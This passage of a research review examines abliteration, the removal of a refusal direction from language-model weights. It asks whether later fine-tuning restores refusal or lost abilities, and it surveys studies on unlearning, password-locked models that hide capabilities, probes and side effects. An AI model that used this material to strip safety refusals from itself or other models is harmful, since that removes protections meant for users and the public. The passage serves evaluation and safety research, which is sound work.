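| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

Glass and colleagues summarise each result with a preservation score, the share of the edit's effect on behaviour that survives training:

preservation = (source − trained) / (source − edited)

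The score is the share of the edit's reduction in refusal that remains after healing. It is 100% if refusal stays where the edit put it and 0% if refusal returns to the source model's level. For Qwen3-14B, refusal was 99 in the source model, 12 after the edit and 86 after SFT, so the score is (99 − 86) / (99 − 12), or about 15%. Scores after SFT ranged from 56% for Llama-3-8B to −4% for SOLAR-10.7B, with a mean of 31%. After RLHF the mean was 98%.

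With only 100 prompts, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for SOLAR's score runs from −20% to 10%. The researchers repeated one condition, RLHF on Qwen3-14B, five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%, so chance differences between training runs were small there. But RLHF barely changed that model's refusal rate, and repeated SFT runs might vary more.

The control shows that this SFT does not weaken refusal in an intact model. Glass and colleagues also take it as confirmation that SFT reversed the edit's effect rather than making any model refuse more. The control is weaker evidence for this second claim, because four of the five source models already refused at least 96% of the prompts and had almost no room to rise. The fifth, SOLAR, rose from 60% to 79%, about three standard errors. The training may therefore have taught some refusal as well as restoring what the edit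 had suppressed.

After the same training, the edited SOLAR refused 17 points less often than the unedited control. The edit therefore still had some effect, although SOLAR's near-zero preservation score suggests that none survived.

### Why did SFT and RLHF differ?

Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the gap between SFT and RLHF to the methods, since the two used different data and settings. Their weight measurements imply that SFT moved the edited matrices roughly five times as far as RLHF did along a typical direction. RLHF might have restored more refusal if it had changed the models as much. The researchers don't report refusal rates for unedited models after RLHF, so its effect on refusal in an intact model is unclear.

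Their preferred explanation is the pressure the data puts on the edited behaviour. Refusals in the SFT data train the model directly to refuse. RLHF gives a sparser signal and can only strengthen answers the model produces, and the edited models rarely produced refusals.

A second edit, which made the same five models answer more briefly, gave partial support. OpenOrca contains little that specifically encourages long answers, and on average 73% of this edit's effect survived SFT, compared with 31% for refusal. But the three Llama models kept all of the effect, while SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. Because SOLAR lost most of the effect of both edits, including the one the data did not obviously oppose, something about the model must matter too.

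Ordinary training can also reduce refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned unedited models on 100 harmless examples that contained no refusals. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then gave unsafe answers to 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%. Ten examples of refusal brought that share down to zero. It is therefore plausible that the roughly 260 refusals among 262,000 examples in the study by Glass and colleagues affected how much refusal returned. However, Glass and colleagues did not vary the number of refusals, and the two studies differ in their data and learning rates. Nobody has yet shown how much refusal would have returned without those examples.

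Healing a pruned model can also change how often it refuses. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of small models with deleted layers, pruning lowered refusal of unsafe prompts in every model family. Healing then raised refusal in some families and lowered it in others, and the share of safety data and the length of training also affected it. The study recommends reporting both how often a model refuses unsafe prompts and how often it refuses harmless prompts that look unsafe. Glass and colleagues measured only the first rate, so their results would not show whether some of their trained models had become too cautious.

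### How much of the edit did training reverse?

The obvious explanation for returning refusal is that training put the deleted direction back. Glass and colleagues tested this in the weights. Recall that abliteration replaces a matrix W with W′ = W − r rᵀW. The row rᵀW lists how strongly each of the matrix's inputs writes along the refusal direction r, and a full edit sets every number in it to zero. If W″ is the matrix after further training, the vector recovery ratio is

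ρ = (‖rᵀW″‖ − ‖rᵀW′‖) / (‖rᵀW‖ − ‖rᵀW′‖)

where the double bars stand for length. A ratio of 0 means that the matrix writes along r no more strongly than it did just after the edit, and a ratio of 1 means that it writes as strongly as in the source model.

For example, if a matrix has two inputs and rᵀW is (3, 4), the length of rᵀW is 5. The edit changes rᵀW to (0, 0). If training then changes it to (0.03, 0.04), its length is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01. A result of (0.04, −0.03) has the same length and therefore the same ρ, but it is perpendicular to the original row, so it restores none of it.

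A different measure, the reversal fraction, separates these cases. Let E = W′ − W be the edit and U = W″ − W′ the change made by training. Then

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the dot product of the two matrices, taken entry by entry. Training that exactly undid the edit would have U = −E and a reversal of 100%. In the example, the row (0.03, 0.04) counts as a reversal of 1% and the row (0.04, −0.03) as 0%. For a full edit the two measures have a simple relation: the reversal fraction is ρ multiplied by the cosine between the new row and the old one.

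The 20 runs covered five models, two edits and two kinds of training. The mean ratio was 0.004, and no run reached 0.02. For refusal after SFT, where behaviour changed most, the mean was 0.010. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. In the six runs with a full edit, the average cosine between the new and old rows was 0.071. This is higher than normal for unrelated rows of this size, so training may have recovered a little of the old pattern, but nearly all of what it wrote along r was different.

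Training made changes along the edited directions that were on average 2.9 times as large as those along random directions. For the refusal edit, the ratio was higher after RLHF (4.1), where refusal stayed low, than after SFT (2.5), so a high ratio does not indicate that refusal is returning. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar ratio, 2.1 to 2.5, for fine-tuning attacks that weaken refusal. Fine-tuning seems to disturb the refusal direction more than most directions, whether refusal rises or falls.

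Across the 20 runs, the vector recovery ratio had a correlation of 0.23 with the return of the original behaviour, which is not significant (p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since with 20 runs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. SOLAR after SFT had both the largest reversal and the most complete return of refusal. The small size of that reversal is stronger evidence than the correlation that reversing the edit did not restore refusal. SOLAR refused as often as it had before the edit, with over 99% of the edit still in place. If reversing the edit were what restored refusal, a complete return would require a nearly complete reversal.

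### By what route did refusal return?

The edited matrices did not regain their old pattern, so training must have restored refusal mainly through other changes. An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, suggests in its abstract that training "develops alternate pathways". The later paper still favours this explanation but acknowledges that it does not trace the pathways or establish whether they are new or were already in the model.

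Healing might bring refusal back through a different direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, showed that models can learn several directions that each sustain refusal without the others. They found the direction that controlled refusal, blocked it, and trained the model to refuse anyway. They did this ten times, each time blocking every direction found so far. In the resulting Llama 3 8B model, blocking all ten directions raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model trained with just the latest direction blocked in each round, blocking all ten raised the share to 97%.

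SFT on an abliterated model resembles one round of this procedure, because the model has to learn refusal with its usual direction missing. But Coalson and Hong trained on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and they kept the old directions blocked throughout. Ordinary training on an abliterated model can make it write along the old direction again. Their result shows that a model can learn to refuse without the old directions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to this.

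The model might also have had a spare way to refuse from the start. *SafeEvo* (2026) traced refusal circuits, the sets of components that together produce a refusal, while training Llama 3 8B to refuse. It found several valid circuits that shared only some of their components, and those components changed during training. In most models, any spare circuits must be too weak to produce refusal alone, or abliteration would not work. Coalson and Hong make the same objection to the idea that several refusal features make a model robust. But training may only need to strengthen a weak circuit, which should take fewer examples than building a new one.

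Alternatively, the old direction may still contribute to refusal. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR, the edit weakened the direction without removing it. Later layers could have become more sensitive to what was left. The results would not show this, because Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices that write to the residual stream, not those that read from it. These two models had the lowest preservation scores after SFT, as this explanation would predict, but they also come from different families than the other three, so the pattern may have another cause.

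The old direction could matter even in the Llama models. A row's length depends on all its inputs, but harmful prompts may strongly activate only a few of them. A small change to the weights on those few inputs could therefore restore more of the refusal signal than a ratio of 0.01 suggests. Researchers could check this by measuring the trained model's activations along r on harmful and harmless prompts.

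Removing the same direction a second time would be a more direct test. If the model now refuses through a different mechanism, the refusal should survive. Glass and colleagues predict that it would, but they did not test this. They also suggest that the restored refusal may no longer depend on any single direction. Coalson and Hong saw a hint of this in their own models. The last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts, so they suspected that the model was also refusing through mechanisms that a direction can't capture.

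### Self-repair in transformers

Researchers had already found that transformers can compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person played. They disabled the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, one at a time. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss in the token's score.

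In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect on general text when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. This repair was incomplete and erratic, and on some tokens it overshot. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model reads off its answer. This part of the repair needs no backup component, because removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains.

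How much a model seems to repair itself may also depend on how researchers disable the part. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each removal as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value, so setting an activation to zero gives a different dose from setting it to its average. Abliteration sets the component along r to zero, which can be a large dose in a model where that component's average is far from zero.

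Self-repair in this sense cannot explain the results of Glass and colleagues. It happens while the model processes a prompt and requires no change to the weights, so any self-repair was already occurring when the edited models refused 6% of the prompts. The figure rose to 61% only after training. Self-repair is a more plausible explanation for the refusals that remain right after an edit. Young raises this possibility in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* but does not measure it.

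In both phenomena, a behaviour can persist or return without the part that used to produce it. Training alone can create such bypasses. Young cites research in which DPO left a model's ability to write toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. SFT may similarly leave the edit in place and teach the model to refuse by bypassing it.

### Could lost abilities return in the same way?

If training can restore refusal without reversing the edit, the same might be true of arithmetic or knowledge. Glass and colleagues provide no direct evidence for this, because they report no capability benchmark scores in their main results or appendices. Their only check on general ability was KL divergence on harmless prompts, which they used before any further training to select edits with low divergence. Those edits may have left little damage to repair.

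The closest evidence that an ability can return using different neurons comes from much smaller models. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained models to pick out names of people, places and organisations in text. They then deleted the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, and retrained the model on the same task. For DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then recovered to 0.92 after two passes through the data. The concept of a place had moved, partly to earlier layers and often to neurons that had previously responded to something similar.

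This supports the idea of a detour, but the retraining used the same task that the deletion had damaged. Healing often uses general data, where the damaged skill may rarely appear. But even a rare skill could get far more training than refusal did in the SFT data, where only about one example in a thousand was a refusal.

Refusal may also be unusually easy to restore, because it begins with one of a few stock phrases and the rest tends to follow. Guo and colleagues gave a version of Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training and then weakened its refusals with harmless examples. Forcing its answers to begin with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no further training. Arithmetic requires the right intermediate result at every step, so a fixed opening would not make a model good at it. How quickly refusal came back is therefore a poor guide to how quickly or fully other abilities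 would.

The weight measurements show that training wrote very little along the refusal direction in these 20 runs, which eases the worry that healing would recover lost information that way and bring refusal back with it. However, refusal came back anyway, so a healed model may still refuse even if the edit is intact. A rise in capability would not show that the edit had been undone, either. Researchers need to measure refusal, capability and the reversal fraction separately, ideally in a model that the edit had clearly damaged.

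This matters most for safety evaluators who heal a model to find out what it can do. If they measure refusal only before healing, they could mistake refusals that healing restored for missing knowledge and underestimate the risk.

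## Were the lost abilities erased or only harder to use?

The evidence suggests that much of what abliteration seems to remove stays in the model, but nobody has tested this directly in a healed model. In experiments on other kinds of damage, abilities that appeared lost often came back after very little training, and sometimes after none. A 2026 study of four abliterated models found that two endorsed more falsehoods, even though their activations still distinguished true statements from false ones. The published scores for healed models don't show whether training repaired damage or taught the models something new.

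### Four explanations of a recovered score

A model's score could fall after abliteration and return after further training for several reasons. The edit may have erased an ability that the training taught again, or the ability may have survived in a form the model used poorly. The training may instead have added skill that the source model would also have gained from it. Both score changes may also have been noise.

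These explanations make different predictions about how much training is needed, what happens to skills and facts left out of the training, and what a linear probe would show. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true.

| Explanation | Training needed | Untrained skills and facts | Probe after the edit |
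|---|---|---|---|
| Erased and relearned | About as much as for a model that never had the ability | Stay lost | Accuracy falls |
| Survived but poorly used | Little | Return if the edit hid them in the same way | Accuracy holds |
| General gain | Depends on the data, not on the edit | Improve equally in the source model | Accuracy holds |
| Noise | No consistent relation | Show no real loss or gain on new questions | Accuracy holds |

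More than one explanation can be true at once. The fine-tuned Gemma model Deckard Expresso is a simple case of an ability being used poorly, because much of its loss on GSM8K came from leaving out a marker before the answer.

"Erased" can also have a stricter meaning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) count a fact as removed only if the model's weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different (for example, had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948). By this standard, a rank-one edit probably erases few facts completely, because the rest of each matrix still depends on what the model learned. But a skill that needs many correct steps could still become unusable in practice.

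### The same-training control

To separate repair from general gain, researchers can give the source model the same training as the edited one. Suppose the source model scores 60, the edited model 57 and the healed model 60. The recovery fraction is (60 − 57) / (60 − 57), or 100%. Now suppose the source model scores 62 after the same training. The training is worth 2 points even to an undamaged model, so

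specific repair = (healed − edited) − (trained source − source) = (60 − 57) − (62 − 60) = 1

Fine-tuning specifically repaired only 1 of the 3 lost points, so the healed model still scores 2 points lower than it would have without the edit.

The control can also reveal repair that the recovery fraction misses. If the healed model and the trained source model both scored 57, the recovery fraction would be 0%. Yet the edit would no longer lower the score, because the training lowered the source model's score by 3 points and left the edited model's unchanged. The flat GSM8K score of NeuralDaredevil-8B could hide such a repair.

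The calculation assumes that training would add as much to an edited model as to an intact one. It might add more, because an edited model fails more questions and so has more room to improve, or less, because the damage might interfere with learning. The result is also less precise than a single score because it combines four scores. On a test with 1,319 questions, scores near 60% have a standard error of about 1.35 points each. If the errors are independent, the estimate of specific repair has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the test could not distinguish a repair of 1 point from none or from a full 3.

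Labonne did not publish scores for a source model trained on the same preference pairs, so it is unclear how much of Daredevil-8B's 100% average recovery came from repairing the damage and how much from general improvement.

### How quickly does a lost ability return?

Fast recovery is evidence of a surviving ability only if a model that never had the ability learns more slowly. Jain, Kirk and colleagues made this comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. A control model had seen no stories with twists before this last stage.

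One way of removing twists left them in 12% of a model's stories, the same share as in the control. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56%, compared with 31% in the control. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only 16 stories. The training loss, which is firmer evidence, fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had once written twists and never got as low in the control.

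Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves an ability in place and adds a "wrapper", a small change that alters how the model uses it. In one experiment, they took a model that could count the letter a in a string and fine-tuned it to count b. In the training strings, b always appeared one more time than a, so the model could keep counting a and add one. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original skill. Higher learning rates changed the underlying ability more.

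In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' abilities by training them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, this took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information.

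Fine-tuning may hide abilities more shallowly than other processes. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though they still needed little.

Both studies hid abilities through training that also rewarded the models for doing other things well. Abliteration deletes a direction from many layers at once, with no training to keep the remaining parts working together, so it may break computations that a wrapper would leave intact. The password-locked models had also been trained heavily on the hidden task, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this may have made the ability easier to bring out than a naturally hidden one.

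The idea of a wrapper applies more directly to healing, since healing is itself fine-tuning. A small adjustment on top of a damaged model would fit the finding that nearly all of the edit survives further training. The speed of recovery could help test this. If most of NeuralDaredevil-8B's gains came within the first hundred preference pairs, relearning would be an unlikely explanation, but its published scores come from the end of training and don't show when the gains appeared.

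### Do facts outside the training data return?

A model cannot relearn a fact that its training data neither states nor implies. Deeb and Roger built a test on this principle to study unlearning, a group of methods meant to make a model forget chosen information. They divided a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, into five groups of 157. After a model had unlearned all five, they retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Their measure includes the same-training control:

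recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

In tests mainly on Llama 3 8B, the rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. Most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. Unlike the recovery fraction, this rate does not subtract the damaged model's score. In the invented example above, it would be 60/62, or 97%, although only a third of the loss was specifically repaired.

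The test can also detect removal. Deeb and Roger taught models the birth years of fictional people, then applied the same three methods. After two of them, the recovery rate was below 35%, and so was accuracy. A model that had never learned the birth years reached up to 31.2% accuracy on the four-option questions after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and therefore easier to reverse. If so, experiments that use newly taught facts may exaggerate how much an edit erases.

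Later work also found that unlearning mostly hides facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten facts from several models, often more easily with questions that required a chain of reasoning than with direct ones. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gave an unlearned model the opening of the expected answer, up to the missing name, and the model supplied the name about 90% of the time, so the unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual form of the answer.

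Abliteration damages knowledge by accident, so in this respect forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning is a closer comparison than unlearning, which targets particular facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Yet when they retrained the model on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. The same brief retraining still restored accuracy to 96% when done at the end of training on the new people.

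Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced this kind of forgetting to an early stage of training, when learning new facts shifts the activations for all the old facts in the same direction. The model then favours answers like those of the new facts, but the activations for the old facts still differ from one another. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the researchers removed the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the forgotten facts without retraining, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A slower decline, which differed for each fact, remained after the correction and was a real loss.

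Abliteration erases the average activation along the refusal direction, which can cause a similar shift across all prompts. Facts lost through this shift are probably hidden rather than erased. This would not hold for information that varied along the direction from prompt to prompt.

Hidden abilities can fail to return during healing, so a score that stays low afterward does not show that the ability was erased. For one kind of new fact in OLMo 2 1B, the old facts never recovered during further training, although removing a single direction restored most of them. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned after one step of training on the secret itself, but after 50 steps of unrelated training its probability was still below 0.3%. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject outside the locked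 set was not very effective. NeuralDaredevil-8B's arithmetic could therefore be intact but hidden, even though training on general preference data did not raise its score.

Deeb and Roger's test would suit the knowledge measured by MMLU, but they caution that it does not suit skills. Training a model on some sums makes it better at others, so improvement on untrained sums would not show that the skill had survived. Even for knowledge, researchers would need questions that the source model reliably answers correctly in several wordings and the edited model reliably gets wrong. There may be few of these if the edit lowers the MMLU score by less than a point.

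### What can a linear probe show?

If a probe can still recover information after an edit, the edit has not erased it from the activations. One should expect this after deleting a single direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a probe relied on, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was about as accurate as the old one in every case tested, though all the models were small. In one typical case, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

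Jiang illustrates this with an activation that stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe that reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model may still fail if its later layers read only the first entry. If a probe succeeds, this therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it.

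A probe can also miss knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models after one of the unlearning methods, although cleverly worded prompts can still extract the information. Probes read activations, and a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations for a particular prompt.

A probe may also be accurate because of the wording of the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probes were at most about 3 percentage points better. A probe that relies partly on wording would stay accurate even if an edit had damaged the model's knowledge, because the edit does not change the wording.

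### Truth and falsehood in four abliterated models

In 2026, an independent researcher used probes to study the drop in TruthfulQA scores after abliteration. LessWrong, an online forum, automatically rejected the write-up under its rule against text that a language model wrote, helped to write or edited. The rejection is a reason to want confirmation from other work, although it was not based on the measurements.

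The researcher edited a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B, using the careful selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues. The researcher measured how accurately a probe could tell true statements from false ones, and how often the model gave the best true answer a higher probability than the best false one on 790 TruthfulQA questions.

In Qwen, the probe's accuracy barely changed, from 0.873 to 0.867. The share of true answers fell from 0.499 to 0.463, a net loss of about 28 questions, which is too large to attribute to chance. Llama showed the same pattern. In Yi and Gemma, the probe's accuracy also stayed about the same, but the share of true answers did not drop significantly.

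False answers on TruthfulQA are often familiar phrases, so an edit that only made fluent text more likely could produce the same drop. The researcher checked this by comparing the change on each question with the length, word frequency and fluency of the two answers. These features explained at most 3% of the variation between questions, and the average shift toward false answers in Qwen and Llama remained after adjusting for them.

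The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. A language model graded the answers without being told which version had written them, and an answer counted as false only if a second, stronger model also graded it false. The researcher had fixed the predictions and the analysis in advance, with Gemma as a control that was not expected to change.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood, source (%) | Answers with a falsehood, edited (%) |
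|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| Llama | 42.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemma | 31.5 | 30.8 |

In Qwen, 115 answers changed from truthful to false and 20 from false to truthful. The rise in false answers was also significant in Llama, but Gemma's small change was not. The graders agreed only moderately with human labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, grading errors would affect both versions of a model and could not easily produce such a one-sided change.

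The researcher concluded that abliteration left the models' knowledge intact but made them more likely to state popular falsehoods. The evidence for the change in behaviour is good, but the evidence about knowledge is weaker because it has the limitations of any probe. The probe result is also less precise than it looks. If the probe test used about as many statements as the test of the models' answers, the unpaired 95% interval for Qwen would allow a fall in probe accuracy of up to 3.9 points, about the same as the drop in true answers.

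In some cases, the edited model may also have become less likely to answer that something is unknown, which differs from giving a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen answered that the tune has no recorded composer, but the edited version named one. Invented details like this accounted for much of the increase in falsehoods.

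Kazei's experiments support that reading. When asked about facts it had not learned, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes declined to answer and sometimes made up an answer. Pushing its activations against a refusal direction turned most of the refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. The direction seemed to control whether the model declined, not what it knew. However, Kazei changed a small model's activations rather than its weights, and the refusals concerned missing knowledge rather than harmful requests.

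Safety refusals overlap only partly with refusals made for other reasons, such as a request being incomplete or unanswerable. When *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a direction derived from safety refusals, needless refusals of harmless prompts dropped toward zero, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests they refuse for those other reasons. The study also found that the different types of refusal share a substantial component. Abliteration could therefore weaken a model's willingness to admit ignorance without removing it, and by different amounts in different models.

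Other work suggests that the edit can change what a model expresses without changing what it can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) inserted concepts into models' activations and measured how well the models reported that something had been inserted. Removing the refusal direction improved reporting in all five models, by 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points at the best settings, while removing a random direction mostly did not help. A deletion is unlikely to have created a new ability, so the models could probably already detect the insertions but tended not to report them. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* likewise found changes in models' decision-making that a loss of instruction-following did not explain.

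None of these studies repeats the before-and-after probe measurement. The result for Gemma is also unsettled, because an earlier study by another group found that Gemma lost 8.3 points on the standard multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, though the different scoring may partly explain that loss.

If abliteration lowers TruthfulQA scores mainly by changing the answers models give rather than what they know, fine-tuning can raise the scores without reteaching any knowledge. This would explain much of Daredevil-8B's recovery, which came largely from TruthfulQA. The probe study did not test arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about whether that ability was erased.

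### An experiment that would decide the matter

The best starting point is a model with a large, well-measured loss, such as Yi-1.5-9B after Heretic's edit. DECCP's edit of the same model left its arithmetic intact and could serve as a comparison.

Before any training, researchers could add back the average activation along the refusal direction, measured on harmless prompts. This constant contains no arithmetic, so if the GSM8K score recovered, the ability must have survived the edit. Reversing the whole edit would not test this, because it would also restore any information the edit had removed.

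They would then train copies of the source model and both edited models in the same way, some on general text without arithmetic and others on worked problems. Testing after a few examples, then hundreds, then thousands would show how quickly each model improved. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance, and testing on a fresh set of problems would keep a lucky or unlucky choice of questions from being mistaken for damage or repair.

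If the damaged model caught up with the trained source model after a few examples, or after training on general text alone, its arithmetic had probably survived. If it improved only gradually and only with worked problems, it was more likely relearning arithmetic, though a deeply hidden skill could return in the same way. To help distinguish the two, researchers could also train a model that had never been better at arithmetic than the damaged one, and see whether the damaged model learned faster. If all the models gained equally, the training was adding skill rather than restoring it.

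To test knowledge, researchers could apply Deeb and Roger's method to the same models, retraining them on half of the facts that the edit made unavailable and testing them on the other half. They could also train a separate probe on each version of the model and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, which would show whether the information was still present before healing began.

The same-training control is precise enough to use when the loss is this large. The estimate of the specific repair, which combines the four GSM8K scores, would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with a loss of nearly 19.

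## Which changes do capability benchmarks miss?

Capability benchmarks can miss changes in how a model makes decisions and how it describes itself. In a July 2026 study, two abliterated models still followed instructions well, but they predicted rising share prices more often than their source models did when given the same evidence. A healed model could regain its benchmark scores and still keep such a change. No published study appears to have measured this kind of behaviour before an edit, after the edit and after healing.

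### Share price predictions

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła looked for side effects in a task that the source models never refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would go up or down. Every model read the same briefs from four analysts and the same debate transcript, all produced by earlier stages of the automated system.

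The task covered 60 companies over 18 weeks. The four models tested were the official releases of Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and HuiHui AI's abliterated version of each. Each model made every prediction five times, for 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in total. Short-term share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model is more likely to reflect inclination than skill.

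With each prediction, the model also gave its confidence from 0 to 1, a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and a one-sentence "confession" that argued against its own decision. The table shows how the edited versions differed from their sources, with 95% intervals in brackets. Fafuła calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks, because predictions from the same week depend on the same news.

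| Measure | Change in Gemma | Change in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise (points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of confession (words) | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
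| One-week horizons (points) | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The rise in optimism is the best-supported result, because Fafuła had predicted it in writing before collecting the data. The edited version was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family, and in both falling and rising markets. The 15.4% gain in the main index of large Polish companies over the period cannot explain the gap, since the market was the same for both versions.

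The results on doubt are less clear. Fafuła chose the list of uncertainty words only after the run, and the confessions got longer, which lowers any count per 100 words. If the source models' confessions averaged 20 words, the number of uncertainty words per confession would fall from 0.74 to 0.66 in Gemma and from 0.69 to 0.35 in Qwen. The added length could therefore explain much of the drop in Gemma, but probably not in Qwen. If concessions also count as doubt, the edited Gemma expressed slightly more doubt than its source.

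Confidence moved in opposite directions, though Gemma's average fell by less than 0.01. The share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. Almost no prediction in any version fell below 0.45, the threshold set in advance, so it could not be used to compare them. The edited Gemma reported less confidence but changed its prediction between repeated runs no more often than the others did, so stated confidence is a poor guide to how decisively a model will act.

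Fafuła ran no standard capability benchmarks, only checks on the form of the answers. All four versions gave every answer in a valid format. Qwen's two versions also matched on the other checks, such as naming the right number of risks. In 85% of cases, the edited Gemma named a concrete price or level that would change its conclusion, down from 95% before the edit. A general failure to follow instructions is therefore unlikely to have caused the optimism, but these checks don't show that the versions would have scored equally on MMLU or GSM8K.

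Profit would have been a misleading measure of abliteration's effect. On the large companies, the abliterated Gemma gained 0.57% per week in rising markets, while the original model lost 0.04%. In falling markets, the abliterated model lost 0.61% per week, while the original gained 0.05%. Someone who tested both models only in a rising market might have concluded that abliteration had improved Gemma.

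### What could cause the optimism?

Fafuła argues that abliteration did not merely free the models to express what they already "thought", for two reasons. The source models never refused this task, so refusal was not suppressing their opinions. A freed model should also become more confident, and only Qwen did. Neither reason is decisive. A model can hedge without refusing, and Dang and Ngo found that the refusal direction can be active on harmless prompts. The second reason depends heavily on Gemma's very small drop in average confidence.

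A simpler explanation is that the edit made one word more likely. The model answers with one word, "bull" or "bear", so a small, constant push toward "bull", of the kind Dang and Ngo found, would look like optimism in every kind of market. Researchers could test this by replacing the two words with neutral labels and swapping which label means a rise. If the edited model still predicted more rises, the bias would be toward the meaning rather than the word.

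The study also lacks a comparison with a different edit of similar size, such as removing a random direction. When the evidence is balanced, almost any change to the weights might change the decision. If each edit were equally likely to shift it either way, both families would move in the predicted direction a quarter of the time. The intervals show that these two edited models differ from their sources, but two families are too few to show that abliteration generally makes models optimistic. Both edits also came from one publisher, and the study tested the models in only one role and one language, Polish. Fafuła acknowledges that the shift could reflect a general positivity unrelated to finance.

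### Contamination in the toolchain

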